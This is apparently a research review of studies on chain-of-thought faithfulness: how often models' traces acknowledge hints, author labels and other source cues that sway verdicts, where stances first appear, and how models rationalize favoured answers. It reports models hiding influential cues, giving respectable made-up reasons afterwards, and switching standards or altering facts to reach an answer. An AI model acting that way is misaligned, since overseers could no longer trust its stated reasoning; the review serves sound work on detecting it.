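Reporting the flip rate next to the acknowledgement rate is still not enough. Suppose 40% of a model's verdicts flip when the source changes, and 40% of its traces mention the source. The model might mention the source in exactly the verdicts that flip, which would be ideal, or only in verdicts that don't. Researchers therefore need both facts about each verdict, which gives four cases:

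| | Changing the source changes the verdict | Changing the source does not change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **The trace mentions the source** | Mentioned and used: "The agency is reliable, so the bridge probably did shut." | Mentioned and not used: "The agency is reliable, but the traffic count settles it." |
| **The trace does not mention the source** | Used and unmentioned: "Counters malfunction, so the bridge probably did shut." | Neither: "The traffic count settles it." |

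The quotations only illustrate the cases, since nobody can tell from the wording which column a trace belongs in. That takes a swap.

None of the four cases by itself amounts to source-first judgment. When the evidence was weak, swapping the source changed the verdicts of even the invented judge who gave evidence its full weight. A trace can fully disclose a source's influence whether or not the source deserved it.

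### Hints that name an answer

The best-known measurements come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As *Lie to Me* reports, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace can still leave out something that influenced the answer.

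*Lie to Me* repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint. A hint counted as influential only if the answer changed *and* the new answer was the one the hint suggested. The acknowledgement rate was then:

influential hints that the trace acknowledges / all influential hints

This calculation excludes cases where failing to mention the hint would be harmless. By Claude Sonnet 4's stricter count, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates. The models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints attributed to a leaked answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to the professor, and 35.5% of those attributed to the model's own earlier choice.

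DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. *Lie to Me* suggests three reasons: the model may have changed, the paper's standard for acknowledgement may have been looser, and its hints were more explicit. The professor hint, for instance, named the professor's university and field. A byline that appears once at the top of a report is much less conspicuous, so these rates could overstate how often traces mention ordinary sources.

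What the trace mentions also often fails to reach the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words separately in the traces and the final answers of 10,506 responses that had followed a hint:

| Where the words appear | All hints | Professor hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% | 58.8% |
| Trace only | 55.4% | 38.7% |
| Answer only | 0.5% | under 1% |
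| Neither | 11.8% | 2.4% |

Someone who saw only the answers would therefore miss more than half of these cases. The model mentioned the professor more openly than any other influence, but searching for words like "expert" doesn't show whether it gave the professor as its reason.

GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers, partly because many of those answers were a single letter and gave no reasons at all. Other answers were more misleading. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash was told that the answer came from unauthorized access to an answer key, and its answer cited "the provided answer key" without saying that the access was unauthorized. Some answers went further and included a made-up supporting argument.

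### Labels that say who wrote something

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested bylines, which identify the source of a response but, unlike hints, don't indicate which answer to choose. They asked six models to pick the better response in each of 100 pairs of explanations written for the forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5) and 100 pairs of creative pieces from the LitBench benchmark.

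After the two responses, the prompt stated who had supposedly written each one, for example a human and a language model. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the responses alone. They measured how far the verdicts shifted and how often the explanations mentioned the labels. These are the results for the human and language-model labels on creative writing:

| Model | Net shift towards the "human" response (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
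|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 11 | 0% |

On the ELI5 pairs, no model mentioned these labels in more than 2% of its explanations. GPT-4o also favoured a response labelled as written by a "human expert" over one from an unknown source, with a net shift of 18 points, but never mentioned the label.

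Marioriyad and colleagues define their verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the numbers in their tables are net differences. If 30 of 100 verdicts follow the "human" label wherever it goes and 10 follow the "language model" label, 40 verdicts flip but the net shift is 20 points. Each number in the tables is therefore the smallest share of verdicts that could have flipped.

Gemma's result is striking because at least 45 of its 100 verdicts depended on the labels, yet almost none of its explanations mentioned them. The lack of such mentions in GPT-4o's explanations for the ELI5 pairs is weaker evidence of undisclosed influence. The acknowledgement rate covers all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label did not affect. Since GPT-4o's net shift on these pairs was 6 points, a judge that always disclosed the label's influence might have needed to mention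 it in only about 6% of explanations.

How often a model mentions a label can vary by task. Qwen3-235B mentioned whether an author was "educated" in 76% of its ELI5 explanations but in only 13% of those on creative writing, where the label shifted its verdicts by 74 points. On ELI5, it mentioned ethnicity labels in 46% of explanations, but they shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. The model seems to have mentioned these labels without using them, although flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Gender labels had little net effect on any model, and no explanation mentioned them.

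However, the required output format put the choice before a brief reason, so each model committed to a verdict before explaining it, and these explanations were not reasoning traces. GPT-OSS-120B's traces disclosed influences that its answers left out, which shows how much that difference can matter. The six models also date from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The study is good evidence that explanations written after a verdict can omit an influential label, but it doesn't show that a current model's trace would do the same.

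*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests judges, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5, on answers with and without citations. When the judges preferred a cited answer, their explanations described it as better supported or easier to verify. But explanations for ties sometimes mentioned the citations too, especially GPT-5.5's. The paper distinguishes noticing a cue from using it, and says its analysis of the wording can't establish what caused a verdict.

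### Asking the model afterwards

If a trace or explanation doesn't mention the source, researchers can ask the model about it directly. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when researchers know the cause. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Albert Einstein. Then they wrote the opening of the trace themselves, including an instruction to leave Einstein out and a reason for it, and let the model continue as if the words were its own.

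The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name). Across 50 such requests, the inserted text cut the share of lists containing the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked why the item was missing, and counted how often the model gave the inserted reason as its own:

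| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

On average, the three models omitted the extreme reason about 92% of the time. They usually gave a respectable reason instead, for example that they had wanted a diversity of fields.

Some of these rates may be too low. According to the paper's description of its method, the model was asked the question only when the item was missing, but the total of 30,000 answers covers every insertion. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of the runs with a plausible reason. If the total includes those runs, the model disclosed the reason for about 63% of its actual omissions, not 35%. The same correction barely changes the results for extreme reasons.

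The results for plausible reasons are the better guide to source cues, because "I trusted the agency" is not an embarrassing thing to admit. Qwen3-235B's disclosure rate was four times as high for plausible reasons as for implausible ones, so disclosure evidently depends on how a reason sounds. Where the cue appears also matters. When Hao and colleagues put the same instruction in the user's prompt, the model explained the omission as the user's request, and a source's name normally appears in the prompt too.

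In this experiment, the researchers had put the true reason in the trace in plain words, so anyone who read the trace would have found it. The later explanation would usually have misled a reader who relied on it.

### What silence proves

A trace may omit a hint simply because it doesn't record everything that mattered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake this incompleteness for unfaithfulness. They sampled many traces for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would acknowledge the hint. With a professor's hint, the chance rose to nearly 90% at 16 traces for a small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was in the form of metadata or black squares.

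The rise for the professor hint suggests that the models were able to mention it and often happened not to. But a high figure for 16 traces is compatible with a low one for each trace. If every trace independently has a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89

A person who reads a single trace would still miss the source's influence 87% of the time. Sampling more traces is a practical way to detect an influence that only some traces mention, but it doesn't help when none of them mention it.

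A trace's failure to mention the source is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the source didn't matter. If swapping the source changes the verdict, a trace that doesn't mention the source has left out something that affected the verdict. This omission doesn't prove that the model was concealing anything, or that the source had more influence than it deserved.

### Doubts that don't change the estimate

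A mention proves that the model noticed the cue, but not how much weight the model gave it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) shows that what a model mentions and how much weight it gives it can differ greatly. The paper examines whether models that expressed doubts about a source then trusted it less.

Their prompts imitated a workplace chat in which four sources discussed a number. The sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party. In the venture capital scenario, the number was the share of customers a company retained. The other scenarios concerned the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. The model had to produce one estimate.

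The researchers varied how the analyst presented the figure. The analyst either gave a bare number, described a sensible method with valid, impossible or no statistics, or used irrelevant technical jargon with or without statistics. The researchers also varied which sources agreed, whether the sources had disclosed conflicts of interest, and whether the senior colleague's message included signs of seniority.

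The impossible statistic in the venture capital scenario was a 95% confidence interval, a range that indicates how precise an estimate is. The analyst reported 75% retention among 2,400 accounts, with an interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula gives

75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 75% ± 1.7 points

so the reported interval was more than 50 times too narrow.

To measure reliance on the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index:

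SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources' figures. The index is 0 if the model adopts that average and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one trial, the bank's figure was 48%, a customer company's was 80%, and the senior colleague gave none, so c was 64%. The analyst's figure was 75% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 74%. The index was (74 − 64) / (75 − 64), or 0.91, even though the trace described the analyst's interval as "impossibly narrow".

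That trial also shows a weakness of the index, because a model that ignored the analyst and gave the 80% figure about four times the weight of the 48% one would also arrive at 74%. The main comparisons avoid this by using chats where the analyst disagrees with everyone else. If the other figures are 45%, 45% and 48%, no weighting of them can produce an estimate near 75%.

In those chats, impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5's average index was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 showed the largest drop, from 0.58 to 0.48. Overall, adding impossible statistics to a sensible method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Irrelevant jargon, signs of seniority and disclosed conflicts of interest had little effect. The models responded mainly to how the analyst's work was presented, which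 is a different source cue from a name or title.

When the models reviewed the analyst's claim by itself, all six identified the flawed interval at least 95% of the time. They also criticized every valid claim they reviewed, so the request evidently prompted criticism, but general suspicion isn't enough to identify the specific flaw. The advertising flaw was much harder, and no model identified it more than 23% of the time. If a model doesn't question that statistic in the chat, it may just be unable to identify the flaw.

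The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 label each trace by whether the model that wrote it endorsed, questioned, deferred to or discounted the source, or noted a conflict of interest. A trace could receive several labels. GPT-5.4's traces were unavailable, which left five models. In the venture capital scenario, each model questioned the impossible statistic in between 12% and 29% of its traces. In the other two scenarios, no model did so in more than about 6%.

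Traces that questioned the statistic usually endorsed the analyst anyway. Depending on the model, 84% to 96% of them did so in the advertising scenario, 48% to 77% in the venture capital scenario, and 75% to 96% in the disease prevalence scenario, where OLMo 3.1 was an exception at 32%. In one trace, Opus 4.5 wrote that a correlation of 0.97 might be a sign that the analyst's model fitted its own data too closely (overfitting). It then cited the same correlation as a reason to trust the analyst.

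Endorsing the analyst can be reasonable, because the method was sensible and a reader could disregard the impossible interval and still prefer this figure to someone's hunch. But the interval should not make the figure *more* persuasive than the method alone would, and it gives some reason to suspect carelessness or fabrication. The average index is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the endorsements are.

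Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions to check the statistics produced general scepticism rather than selective doubt, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures suggest that some models were a little more selective than this. After an instruction to verify each source's statistics, Opus 4.5's index fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones.

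All the findings about traces depend on the labels, so one of the researchers labeled 100 traces without seeing the model's labels:

| Label | Traces labeled by the model | Traces labeled by the human | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 92 | 87 | 95% | 0.74 |
| Questions | 21 | 24 | 81% | 0.46 |
| Defers to | 79 | 54 | 71% | 0.39 |
| Discounts | 7 | 6 | 97% | 0.75 |
| Notes a conflict of interest | 1 | 3 | 98% | 0.49 |

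The two labelers found questioning about equally often, but they agreed on only 13 of the traces that contained it, so the overall rate of questioning is more trustworthy than any claim about a particular trace. The kappa for discounting is good but is based on very few examples.

Agreement was weakest on deference, the label closest to source-first judgment. The model applied it to 79 traces and the human to 54, apparently because the model counted almost any preference for a source as deference. Pradhan and Goley don't use this label in their main claims. Anyone who wants to detect source-first judgment by reading traces would need a much clearer definition of deference and would have to check it against what happens when the source changes.

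## Where in the trace the verdict first appears

A model that writes "the report is probably true" in its second sentence and reaches the traffic counts only in its tenth seems to have judged conclusion-first. To count such cases across thousands of traces, researchers need a way to identify the first stated stance and measure how early it appears. The term "commitment point" can mean either this first stated stance or the point after which the answer no longer changes, and the two can be far apart in the same trace. Studies that use only the text usually measure the first stated stance.

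### Finding the first stance

As with acknowledgements, researchers can search for the first stance by its wording or have a second model label it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did both in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. For maths problems, they used rules to search for the known answer after phrases such as "therefore" or "the answer is". For multiple-choice questions from a science test and a law school admissions test, they gave a coding model each sentence with the text before it and asked whether the sentence concluded that a particular option was correct. Tentative remarks like "maybe B" did not count.

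They checked both methods against human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that were correctly flagged with the share of real cases found (1 is perfect). The word rules scored 0.82 on maths, and the coding model scored 0.75 on science questions and 0.70 on law questions. The science score is very rough because only seven sentences in that check actually stated an answer.

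Word lists take little compute and give the same result every time, but they work best on questions with short, known answers. They can miss a sentence like "Why would a careful agency get this wrong?", which favors one verdict without using any verdict word, and they can wrongly flag a sentence that only lists the possible verdicts. A coding model is more likely to classify both correctly.

### Early stances in moral disputes

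The most relevant evidence comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict with someone and ask whether they were at fault. The dataset had 100 original posts and 1,100 altered versions. The alterations included adding an irrelevant detail and retelling the story in the third person. Three reasoning models judged who was to blame under three prompts, which produced 9,831 traces.

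Gemini 2.5 Flash coded 9,819 of these traces for early commitment. Its instructions were to skip any opening summary of the story, divide the remaining analysis into thirds, and decide whether the model took a side in the first third, before adequately considering both parties. Calling one person selfish at the start of the analysis counted as taking a side, and so did asking a rhetorical question that presupposed blame. A firm verdict after a balanced discussion did not count. Gemini also had to quote the first sentence of the analysis and the first sentence in which the model took a stance, so that a person could check the coding.

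Gemini separately coded whether the model re-checked its reasoning. Re-checking was strong if it could plausibly have changed the verdict, for example by building the best case for the person the model went on to blame. It was weak if the model only expressed doubt and moved on.

| Model | Early commitment | Strong re-checking | Weak re-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
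| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 21.5% | 64.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4% | 14.0% | 72.0% |
| All traces | 58.3% | 28.4% | 57.1% |

QwQ-32B took a side early most often and seriously tested its view least often. Of its traces with any re-checking, 94.8% contained only the "wait, am I being too harsh?" kind, and 3.7% included the best case for the other side, compared with 19.2% for Claude. The absolute rates of re-checking are uncertain because the share of traces with some re-checking is 85.6% in the paper's appendix but 45.8% in its main text.

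To test the coding of early commitment, people labelled 99 traces, and their labels agreed with Gemini's 87% of the time (kappa 0.71). That is good agreement for a judgment of this kind, but the test covered only part of the definition. The annotators were given the first third of the analysis, already cut out, and judged whether the model had taken a side by then. They didn't check whether Gemini had found the end of the summary correctly, or whether the model had considered both parties first. Gemini also had each trace's final verdict, which could have led it to read a stance into a neutral sentence.

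The prompt's format also affected the early-commitment rate, which was 62.8% when the instructions and the story came in one message and 54.7% when the instructions came in a separate system message. Both prompts asked for the same things in the same order, so formatting alone can produce an 8-point difference between two sets of traces.

### Why the summary has to go

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also located the first stance with a word list and calculated its position:

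position = characters before the first stance / characters in the whole trace

Only 8.9% of traces contain an early stance if "early" means within the first 15% of the whole trace. The share is 58.2% if "early" means within the first third of the analysis, leaving out the summary. Many traces open with a long summary of the story, which pushes the first stance towards the middle even if the model takes a side as soon as the summary ends.

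Suppose a trace has 1,200 characters, of which the first 600 are summary, and the first stance comes at character 720. Its position in the whole trace is 720/1,200 = 0.60, which looks late. Its position in the analysis is

(720 − 600) / (1,200 − 600) = 0.20

which is early by the one-third rule. Neither change would have been enough on its own, since 0.60 is above one third and 0.20 is above 15%.

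The rise from 8.9% to 58.2% therefore combines two changes, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Comparing the 58.2% with chance is more informative. If first stances were spread evenly through the analysis, only a third of them would fall in its first third.

The word list's 58.2% is almost identical to the coding model's 58.3%, but the two methods may have picked out different traces. The word list does not check whether the model that wrote the trace had considered both sides, and the coding model can catch a stance expressed without any of the listed words.

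### Exam questions look different

Roytburg and colleagues examined traces in which twelve models with published weights solved exam problems correctly. The answer typically first appeared 87% to 89% of the way through, and before the halfway mark in only 10% to 16% of the traces.

Part of the contrast with moral disputes comes from different definitions. Roytburg and colleagues ignored tentative answers, whereas a single loaded adjective could count as a stance in the moral disputes. Roytburg and colleagues also looked for the correct answer, so a model that guessed wrong at first and corrected itself later would appear to have answered late.

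A looser definition gives earlier positions. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a model find every candidate answer in maths traces, right or wrong, and measured the first one's position as its line number divided by the total number of lines. People checked 426 extracted candidates and judged 94% of the extractions correct. On average, 17% to 48% of a trace came after the first candidate, depending on the model. Of the later passages that reached an answer again, more than 90% left it unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

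In maths, the first stated answer is usually the final one. That doesn't make it a prejudgment, because the model has normally done the calculation before it states the answer. A stance 30% of the way through a trace could come after the model has examined all the evidence or before it has examined any, so the condition about considering both sides is the most important part of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's definition, but their human check left it out.

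### What an early stance cannot prove

An early stance may mean only that the case is easy. Kang and colleagues found that the first answer came earlier on easier problems. If a report said that the Alder Street bridge had turned into cheese, a model could reasonably say "false" in its first sentence. Researchers comparing early-stance rates between two sources would therefore need claims of equal difficulty.

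The stance also doesn't show what caused it, because the model has processed both the byline and the traffic counts before it starts to write. The model can also settle on an answer internally before that answer becomes readable, and *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures this gap.

An early stance may also change later in the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test on arithmetic problems, in which researchers ask the model for an immediate answer at many points in the trace. They count the model as committed only from the point after which all these answers are correct. Models could often give the right answer at the very start, but most did not become committed in this sense until near the end.

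A stance that appears late in the trace does not prove that the model was undecided until then, either. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, studied 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter model adopted a wrong answer planted in the prompt but never mentioned the planted sentence. That sentence was a fabricated clinical claim in half the cases and simply asserted the answer in the other half. They cut each trace at regular intervals, placed the text before the cut under the same question without the planted sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining tendency to give the wrong answer had to come from the text already written.

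The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the planted sentence gave fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. A bare assertion is closer to a source cue that names an answer, and most of those traces would look undecided for a long time. However, Linzmayer and Elhadad had no comparable traces without a planted sentence, so the late rise could partly reflect where this model normally settles on an answer.

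### Changing the required order

Researchers can also set the order of the verdict and explanation and see whether the verdict changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models without separate reasoning traces to judge the 100 original posts, once with the verdict first and once with the explanation first. The verdict differed in 22.8% of cases. The table compares this rate with how often verdicts changed when the instructions moved to a system message, and how often the same model gave different verdicts on an identical prompt.

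| Model | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 9.8% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 8.3% |

Changing the order altered clearly more verdicts than chance would, but moving the same instructions elsewhere altered almost as many. These changes therefore don't show that models judge more carefully when they explain first, and the disputes have no agreed correct answers that could settle the question.

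In a similar test, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*) had three models play survey respondents with opinions on affordable housing, and compared the choices the models gave directly with those they gave after a brief explanation. The answers differed in 20.6% to 35.3% of cases, depending on the model. Each answer came from a separate run with some randomness, so the explanation may not have caused all of these differences.

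Explaining before answering doesn't always improve accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that chooses among statements about an image. With a 7-billion-parameter model, asking for the answer before the reasons cut the system's error measure from 0.092 to 0.050. The designers wanted to keep the model's mistaken reasoning about a wrong option from affecting its choice. Treating every verdict-first response as suspect would penalize this system for an order that made it more accurate.

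### Delaying the verdict in a fact-checking model

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. It can fill in a verdict at the end of the text before it writes the justification that appears earlier.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested one such model, LLaDA-8B, on real claims from a fact-checking dataset. The prompt included the relevant evidence, and the model had to answer true or false with a justification of about 48 tokens (words or parts of words). It was right 86.2% of the time when asked for the verdict first and 89.0% when asked for the justification first. In both cases, it filled in the verdict within the first few steps, even when the verdict came after the justification in the text.

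Devasier then blocked the model from filling in the verdict until it had completed a given share of the text:

| Share completed before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter made no difference because it consisted mostly of formatting. After that, the model often favoured the correct verdict at first but abandoned it as its justification grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift and attributes it to errors that accumulate in the justification and override a good first assessment.

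LLaDA's accuracy with the longest delay may be about what a program would score by always answering "false". In a related test, Devasier reports an accuracy of 17.2% on true claims, 73.4% on false ones and 57.3% overall, which implies that about 71% of the claims were false. If the delay test used the same claims, always answering "false" would have scored about 71%.

In that related test, Devasier first made the model start from the wrong verdict and write a justification for it. The model defended the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, using faulty logic, invented facts or other errors, and contradicted it in the other 44%. Devasier then hid giveaway words such as "true" and "supported" in these justifications and had the model fill in only the verdict. This produced the 57.3% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by human fact-checkers.

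The model's verdict therefore depended heavily on the justification when the justification came first, even though the model normally chose its verdict before writing a justification. Its early verdicts were also mostly right, presumably because it could draw on the evidence in the prompt. Writing the conclusion first worked better here, and doing so doesn't imply that the model would have ignored good reasons. The experiment covers one small model with very short justifications, and delaying the verdict forced the model to work in an unusual order. A left-to-right model with room for a long trace might well benefit from reasoning first.

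### Marking the source and the evidence

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's method records where a model first takes a side. Researchers could extend it to study source-first judgment by also recording where the model first judges the source and where it first uses evidence. No published study appears to have marked all three positions in the same traces.

Some studies come close to measuring where the verdict first appears. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) had three models rate the reliability of 2,302 news sites and give keywords as justification, but keywords don't show what came first in a model's reasoning. Pradhan and Goley coded traces for doubt about or endorsement of a source, but didn't record where in the trace it appeared.

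*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) measured where in the trace a model turns away from the correct answer to a science question after a user suggests a wrong one. Duszenko had the model complete each trace 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In an 8-billion-parameter model, these anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the trace. They contained the word "user" ten times as often as the sentences that committed the model to a correct answer. This suggests that the influence of whoever proposed the answer often appears early in the trace and is stated explicitly.

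The result needs replication, though. Duszenko counts 1,462 such anchors, but only 101 traces ended in agreement with the user, which makes more than 14 per trace. To contain that many, a trace's chance of a correct answer would have to fall by half and recover repeatedly. A user's suggestion is also a different cue from a publisher's name, and Kumar and Chopra found that models can respond to the two quite differently.

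For the extended coding, "the agency reports that the bridge was shut" should count as a mention of the source, and "the agency has a good record" as a judgment of it. Likewise, repeating the traffic count is only summary. The model uses the count when it says what the number implies for the claim. Applied to the two invented Alder Street traces, which have three sentences each, these rules give:

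| | Trace that rejects the report | Trace that accepts the report |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment of the source | Sentence 1 | Sentence 1 |
| First stance | Sentence 1 ("probably did shut") | Sentence 3 |
| First use of evidence | Sentence 2 | Sentence 2 |
| Final verdict | Sentence 3, the opposite of the first stance | Sentence 3, the same as the first stance |

A coder looking only for early stances would flag the first trace, in which the model changed its view because of the evidence, and pass the second, in which the model dismissed the evidence. Coders should therefore also record whether the stance changes after the model discusses the evidence.

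Even that would miss some cases. In one of Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats, the analyst gave 49% and the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's confidence interval suspicious before it settled on an estimate, which looks like the right order. But it then planned to answer 52% to 55%, more than four fifths of the way from the others' average to the analyst's figure.

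The coder's own opinion of a source could also distort the labels. Pradhan and Goley replaced the sources' roles with random codes before their coding model read the traces, and the same precaution would work for publishers' names. Hiding the final verdict would help too. Researchers should vary whether the source or the evidence comes first in the prompt, since the model may discuss them in the same order in its trace.

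The extension would be worth using only if its labels predicted behaviour. To test this, researchers could code traces for claims on which they had already swapped the source and reversed the evidence. In some traces, the model may judge the source and then take a stance before using any evidence. If this pattern is no more common when the verdict stays the same after the evidence is reversed than when it changes, the order of the text is not a useful sign of source-first judgment.

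## How models argue for an answer they already favour

In the invented Alder Street trace that accepts the agency's report, the model questions the counter but not the agency. A check for early stances misses this fault. In other traces, the model changes its standard to suit the favoured answer, alters a fact, or reaches a conclusion that its reasons don't support. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception in language models, also describes valid-sounding arguments that stress the supporting points and play down the opposing ones. The sentences in such an argument can all be true, so checking them one by one won't expose the problem.

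Researchers noticed the problem before today's reasoning models existed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues worded prompts to bias a model's answers. The models wrote elaborate justifications without mentioning the superficial features of the prompt that had determined their answers. The study left open whether models also do this when nobody has planted a bias.

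### Asking a question in both directions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with pairs of ordinary questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They wrote 4,834 pairs on topics such as film release dates and lake locations. Exactly one question in each pair has the answer "Yes", so a model that answers "No" to both contradicts itself.

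When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly compared the hemispheres and answered "No" in 99% of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "No" in 63% of runs, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who read only the second answer would think the model was being pedantic. You could defend using either standard for both questions, but not switching standards in a way that produces "No" each time.

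A model's answers vary from run to run, so an occasional contradiction proves little. But if the order of the names made no difference, the model's shares of "No" for the two questions would add up to about 100% instead of 162%.

Arcuschin and colleagues had each model answer every question 10 times. They flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, and if the errors matched a general lean towards "Yes" or "No" on questions of that kind. These are the shares of pairs they flagged:

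| Model | Flagged | Model | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no chat training) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
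| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

The lower rates are hard to interpret because some questions were ambiguous. One of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 2% of the pairs ambiguous, which is more than the share flagged for nine of the 16 entries. In one flagged pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that each of two cities was smaller than the other, but published figures for one of them, Mérida, range from 27 to 59 square kilometres. Ambiguity can't plausibly explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%.

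More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer for lack of information when its thinking budget was short, but with a long budget it declined far less often and sometimes made up reasons for a "Yes" or "No".

### Switched arguments and altered facts

A model could contradict itself without rationalizing. Reversing the names might change which facts it recalls, and its answer might then follow from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues haven't ruled this out, but they think rationalization is more likely.

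The researchers' best evidence comes from pairs in which the model used the same facts both times but reasoned from them differently, which differences in recall can't explain. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the median share of such pairs was 18%. However, another model labelled the pairs, and when the researchers checked such labels, agreement was only moderate.

A median of 52% of flagged pairs contained altered facts but no switch of argument, which is weaker evidence that the answer came first. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly dated the film *Taal* to 1999, but gave years from 1987 to 2013 when asked directly when *Puratchikkaaran* came out. It answered "Yes" in all 25 runs when asked whether *Taal* was the later film, and in 23 of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* was. These shares add up to 192%, but they would add up to about 100% if the date it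 chose didn't depend on the question.

The date therefore depended on the question. The model may have leaned towards "Yes" and supplied a date to match, or each wording may have suggested a different date. Experiments that push a model into a wrong answer and then look for invented facts test this more directly.

A lean towards "Yes" or "No" and a publisher's name are also different causes of biased reasoning. But the method of comparing two traces in which the model should apply the same standard carries over to judgments of sources.

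### When a model starts out confident

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined how strongly a model favoured an answer before it had written any reasoning. They worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions. For each question Q, they calculated the probability P(Aᵢ | Q) that the model gave to each of the n options without reasoning, and measured its uncertainty by the entropy:

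H = −[Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)] / log n

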